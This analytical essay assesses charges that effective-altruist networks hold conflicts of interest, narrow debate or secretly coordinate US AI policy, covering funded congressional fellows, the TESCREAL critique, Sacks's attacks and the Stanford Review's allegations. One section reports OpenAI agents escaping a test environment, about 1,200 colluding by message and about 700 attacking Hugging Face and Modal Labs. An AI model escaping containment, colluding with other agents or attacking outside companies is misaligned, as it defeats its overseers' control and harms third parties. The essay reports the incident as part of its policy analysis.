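Some people in these networks have had clear conflicts of interest, and the networks' money may have narrowed the debate about AI in Washington. No public evidence shows that they secretly coordinate AI policy. Critics often treat these three charges as one, but each needs a different kind of proof.

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose job calls for impartial judgement also has money, a relationship or another job that could sway it. Records of the job and the outside interest are enough to prove a conflict, even if the person does nothing wrong. To show that a shared outlook narrows debate, a critic has to identify neglected topics and explain why they would otherwise have received more attention. Debate can narrow this way without a plan, because people who have read the same books tend to fund and hire each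 other. Proving secret coordination would require messages, instructions or payments that connect people to a common plan, and some sign that they hid it, since groups that campaign together openly are doing ordinary politics.

### Who paid the congressional fellows?

In 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license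 companies working on advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy had ties to the companies that such a law would cover. It had given a grant to OpenAI, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance and policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his investment back into philanthropy. Even if Muehlhauser never gained financially, he had a conflict of interest because he worked on the funder's AI policy while helping to govern a company that the policy would affect.

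Politico also listed Open Philanthropy's grants to organisations that advise the government or campaign on AI. The grants in the table total about $121 million.

| Recipient | Grants | Link to policy or the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Institute | Nearly $3 million, 2022 | Pays fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks |
| RAND, a think tank | $15.5 million, 2023 | Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, became an Anthropic trustee that year |
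| Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $97 million, 2019 and 2021 | Its experts testify to Congress on AI risk |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million, 2022 | Organised a 2023 letter on extinction risk that people at the labs signed |

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because few other companies could afford to comply. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden only companies with vast resources and spare start-ups building less dangerous systems. Both could be right, because a start-up with a small model would need no licence until it tried to compete with OpenAI. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had said that June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", which counts against the view that the fellows were promoting it on his company's behalf.

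The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay fellows who work in Congress or the federal government, and other groups, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund them. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, thought fellows should avoid issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

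Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It had also written that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so the interest in these risks looks more like a preference than a test of belief.

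Horizon already disclosed a good deal by publishing its fellows' biographies on its website, but a voter reading Blumenthal's plan would not have known to look there. Stretton's rule would have a larger drawback, because Congress has few staff who understand AI, and a fellow hired for that expertise would be barred from much of the work. A narrower rule could keep fellows away only from provisions that affect a company in which their funder has a stake, much as Christiano now recuses himself from OpenAI matters in his government job. Politico reported that fellows appeared to be helping to write AI bills, but not that any had written a clause to favour a lab.

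### TESCREAL and the narrowing of debate

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, had a different complaint about the fellows. He told Politico that Congress focuses on technology so briefly that it may get only one chance to deal with AI. If lawmakers use it to address extinction risk, he said, they may do nothing about biased or intrusive systems already in use. A RAND spokesperson replied that analysts could and should discuss both.

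Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru go much further. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they treat as one bundle:

- transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology;
- extropianism, an optimistic early form of transhumanism;
- singularitarianism, the belief that superintelligent machines are coming and should come;
- cosmism, which looks forward to intelligent life spreading through space;
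- rationalism, meaning the community around LessWrong;
- effective altruism; and
- longtermism.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Timnit Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the paper she and Émile Torres published in 2024. They argue that the ideals behind AGI are rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that many of the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among the people trying to build it. In their view, those people talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

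Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, which is central to Jaiswal's (2025) summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Engineers can test a bridge or a drug because they know what it is for. AGI is supposed to do almost anything, so nobody can list the conditions under which it has to work or establish that it is safe. This argument does not depend on their account of the history, and MIRI's leaders, whom Gebru and Torres criticise, would accept much of its conclusion.

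The historical argument has drawn most of the objections. Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, complained that Gebru and Torres treat separate philosophies as a monolith and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said sarcastically that he was apparently great friends with cosmists, though he had never met one. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who write from the left, called TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that lumps together movements with incompatible beliefs. The philosopher Seth Lazar found the argument highly polemical and thought it ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical depends on the reader.

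The label fits some people well, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who have both called themselves transhumanists. It fits Hassabis less well, and it hardly fits an effective altruist who cares only about global poverty. A shared intellectual ancestry is also weak evidence of what people believe now. The correlation coefficient is not eugenic just because the eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics.

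Torres is more persuasive about the similarity between people who fear AGI and "effective accelerationists", who want to build it as fast as possible. On DAIR's page, Torres describes the two groups' visions of the future as "more or less identical". AI Impacts makes a similar point to explain why safety researchers and AI builders mix so easily.

Whether this outlook pushed other subjects off the agenda is harder to establish, because they may have had little chance of getting onto it anyway. In March 2026 the Trump administration published an AI policy framework that left out algorithmic bias, transparency, environmental harm and most questions of privacy (Smith 2026, *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*). One of its lead architects was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar and is among the fiercest opponents of effective altruism in Washington.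 Effective altruists may have drawn attention away from bias in 2023, but they can't be blamed much for its absence from a framework that Sacks helped write.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks had attacked Anthropic since at least May 2025, when he said on a podcast that its warnings had an "agenda" behind them. That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article on a partisan site, collects these remarks.

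In November 2025 Sacks widened the charge, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, and described the movement as top-down.

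Weiss-Blatt's work is good evidence that the money is concentrated. But her total of more than $1 billion covers research on existential risk as well as advocacy, so it is not the budget of a publicity campaign. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap is very weak evidence about American donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than what the billionaires talk about.

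Sacks left his formal role by April 2026 but continued his criticism. In August he attacked a proposal, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis, for an industry body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that it would delay American companies until China won. His argument about regulatory capture is close to the one Raji made in 2023, though their politics are nearly opposite. Sacks has his own financial interest in the matter, since he is a venture capitalist and investors in start-ups usually benefit from light regulation.

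Senior officials joined in that September. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the ideology "dangerous", according to Forlini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) cites an Axios report on a White House memo that called the movement catastrophist, globalist and sectarian. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer and an ally of Trump, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

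The officials had practical reasons for the attacks. The administration feared that regulation would help China and that a slowdown would hurt a stock market full of AI companies. It had also fallen out with Anthropic over the military use of its models. These motives don't prove the officials wrong, but most of what they said was about the movement's character, and a movement can be sanctimonious without running a secret campaign. The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

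Some of the lobbying deserves scrutiny. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* examined Humans First, a campaign that presents the case for AI rules to Trump's supporters. It quoted a claim that the wider movement had hired about half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". If voters don't know who started or paid for such a campaign, that is a disclosure problem. But more than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including Steve Bannon, signed the Humans First letter asking him to approve the most powerful models before release, and they may have signed because they agreed with it.

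Opponents of regulation also have rich donors. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira lists a New York Times report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed out of giving a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes regulation.

### The Stanford Review's chain of links

The Stanford Review, a student publication, made a more detailed case than the officials did. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. It based this claim on a series of events between July and September 2026 and the personal ties of people involved in each.

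The series begins on 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The Review says over 1,200 agents colluded to escape. METR's more precise August report says about 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Review claims only that effective altruists exploited the breach, not that they caused it.

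**The bills in Congress.** Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act. The Review reports that Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's campaign contributors and first among Obernolte's. Such rankings usually combine gifts from a company's staff and its political committee, because US law bars companies from giving directly to candidates. The rankings suggest that people at Anthropic like both men, but Lieu said in his press release that he introduced his bill because of the breach. Obernolte was revising an existing bill, so he had presumably started work before the breach.

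On 28 July lab employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools would be for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The Review misreports the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down, but someone who opposes a slowdown today could still want the government to be able to arrange one.

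The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch and 1,224 a day later, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signers included Amodei and four other Anthropic founders, by Notebookcheck's count, as well as OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Shane Legg. Some of them have documented ties to the rationalists, but that senior people from competing companies signed suggests the letter appealed well beyond one social circle.

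The Review learned from the letter's acknowledgements that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. The Review says that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on an effective altruist forum since 2015, spoke at a conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. If so, he clearly has a background in the movement. The Review adds that Longview received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund, but FTX collapsed in 2022, two years before the Review says Hedley's directorship began.

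The case against his colleague Steven Adler is weaker. Adler once worked for an institute whose founder the Review calls an effective altruist, and he donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic. The donation suggests that he and Anthropic wanted some of the same candidates to win, but not that either directed the other.

The Review names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute as funders of Encode, and says that Tallinn founded and leads both. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute with other people, so his part in its current decisions would need separate evidence. The Review does not connect this funding to Tallinn's early investment in Anthropic, which would be more useful. A coordinated slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead or cut its revenue, so it isn't obvious whether his shares give him a reason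 to support or oppose one. He still has a financial stake in the outcome, and Encode's readers should know about it.

METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the breach on 26 August. The Review traces both groups and the report's authors to effective altruism. Its main claims about METR's origins are right, since METR began inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The Review also says one of the authors, Ajeya Cotra, is married to Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board two weeks after the report on OpenAI appeared. If he was already discussing the seat, she had a serious conflict of interest. But that conflict would have given her a reason to be lenient with OpenAI, whereas the Review suspects the investigators of helping to build up a crisis. OpenAI had also disclosed the breach itself, and it published its own account the same day as the report.

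The best evidence of planning is the timing of Jacob Coxon's announcement on 8 September that he had quit Anthropic. According to the Review, The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes, including that of Encode's general counsel. If these times are right, Coxon must have spoken to the newspaper beforehand and very probably told some sympathetic people when he would post.

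That is planned publicity, and the post drew more than 170 million views. But people who leave a company to criticise it often talk to a reporter first. A message from Encode urging Coxon to resign, or an offer of money if he did, would be evidence of a coordinated campaign. He also attacked Anthropic by name ten weeks before it sold shares to the public, so it is unlikely that the attack was arranged on Anthropic's behalf.

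Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it within hours. The Review treats such sudden agreement among rivals as suspicious. A simpler explanation is that the breach frightened them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported in July that Altman felt it "viscerally" and later said the industry might have to pace AI development. A lab that slows down alone loses ground, so an executive who wants to slow down has good reason to wait until a rival proposes it and then agree quickly. Musk had also spent much of the year fighting OpenAI in court, which makes him an unlikely partner in a secret plan with Altman.

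The Review's case rests on ties and timing, since it published no message or instruction connecting these events. Ties are weak evidence here because they are common in the field, as Coefficient Giving's career survey suggests. Anyone who looks up ten AI safety researchers will probably find several such ties, whether or not the ten are working together. Even Sacks is close to the network by this method. He was an early executive at PayPal, whose co-founder Peter Thiel funded the Singularity Institute.

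The same problem affects other attempts to map the movement. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* recounts how right-wing commentators began to suspect a campaign soon after Coxon's post, traced the funding of groups such as METR and kept finding effective altruists. The commentators were looking at people who already agreed about AI risk, so they were likely to find shared donors.

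The 2023 Politico article contains a better example of quiet lobbying. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted discretion because the draft wasn't final. The email is evidence that one well-connected person privately promoted a policy, and nothing comparable has emerged about the events of 2026.

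### Replies, and critics from the same circles

Effective altruist organisations mostly answer that the movement is too loosely organised to conspire. It has no leader or spokesperson, which Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP was a good thing (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a former Anthropic trustee, said that some of the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them in good faith. He also said that global health has received much more of the movement's money than AI for many years.

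The lack of a leader does not rule out a coordinated campaign, because a large funder can steer a field without giving orders. Robinson's point about money is a better argument against one, because a movement that existed to control AI would presumably spend most of its money on AI.

Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay helped inspire effective altruism, at first thought the Department of War's slogan was satire. His *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. The estimate is a good answer to people who call effective altruism a cult, but it doesn't show who organised a letter about AI.

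Other commentators defend the movement only in part. An Economist editorial, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, calls the charges of fanaticism "too crude" but agrees that effective altruists can reach odd conclusions. From the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the philosophy gives very rich people a moral excuse for getting richer, though it accepts that some effective altruists fund worthy projects.

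Some of the labs' harshest critics come from the same circles as their staff. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi answers the charge of regulatory capture by pointing out that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, and that some of the most worried employees have felt they had to resign before they could speak. A company that wanted to spread fear would presumably let them talk, although it might prefer to control the message itself.

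Holly Elmore of PauseAI US wants an international treaty to halt frontier development. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore calls Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic and says nobody who works there can be serious about safety. She also attacks Coefficient Giving and Yudkowsky, and accuses thezvi of regulatory capture, the same charge Sacks makes against Anthropic.
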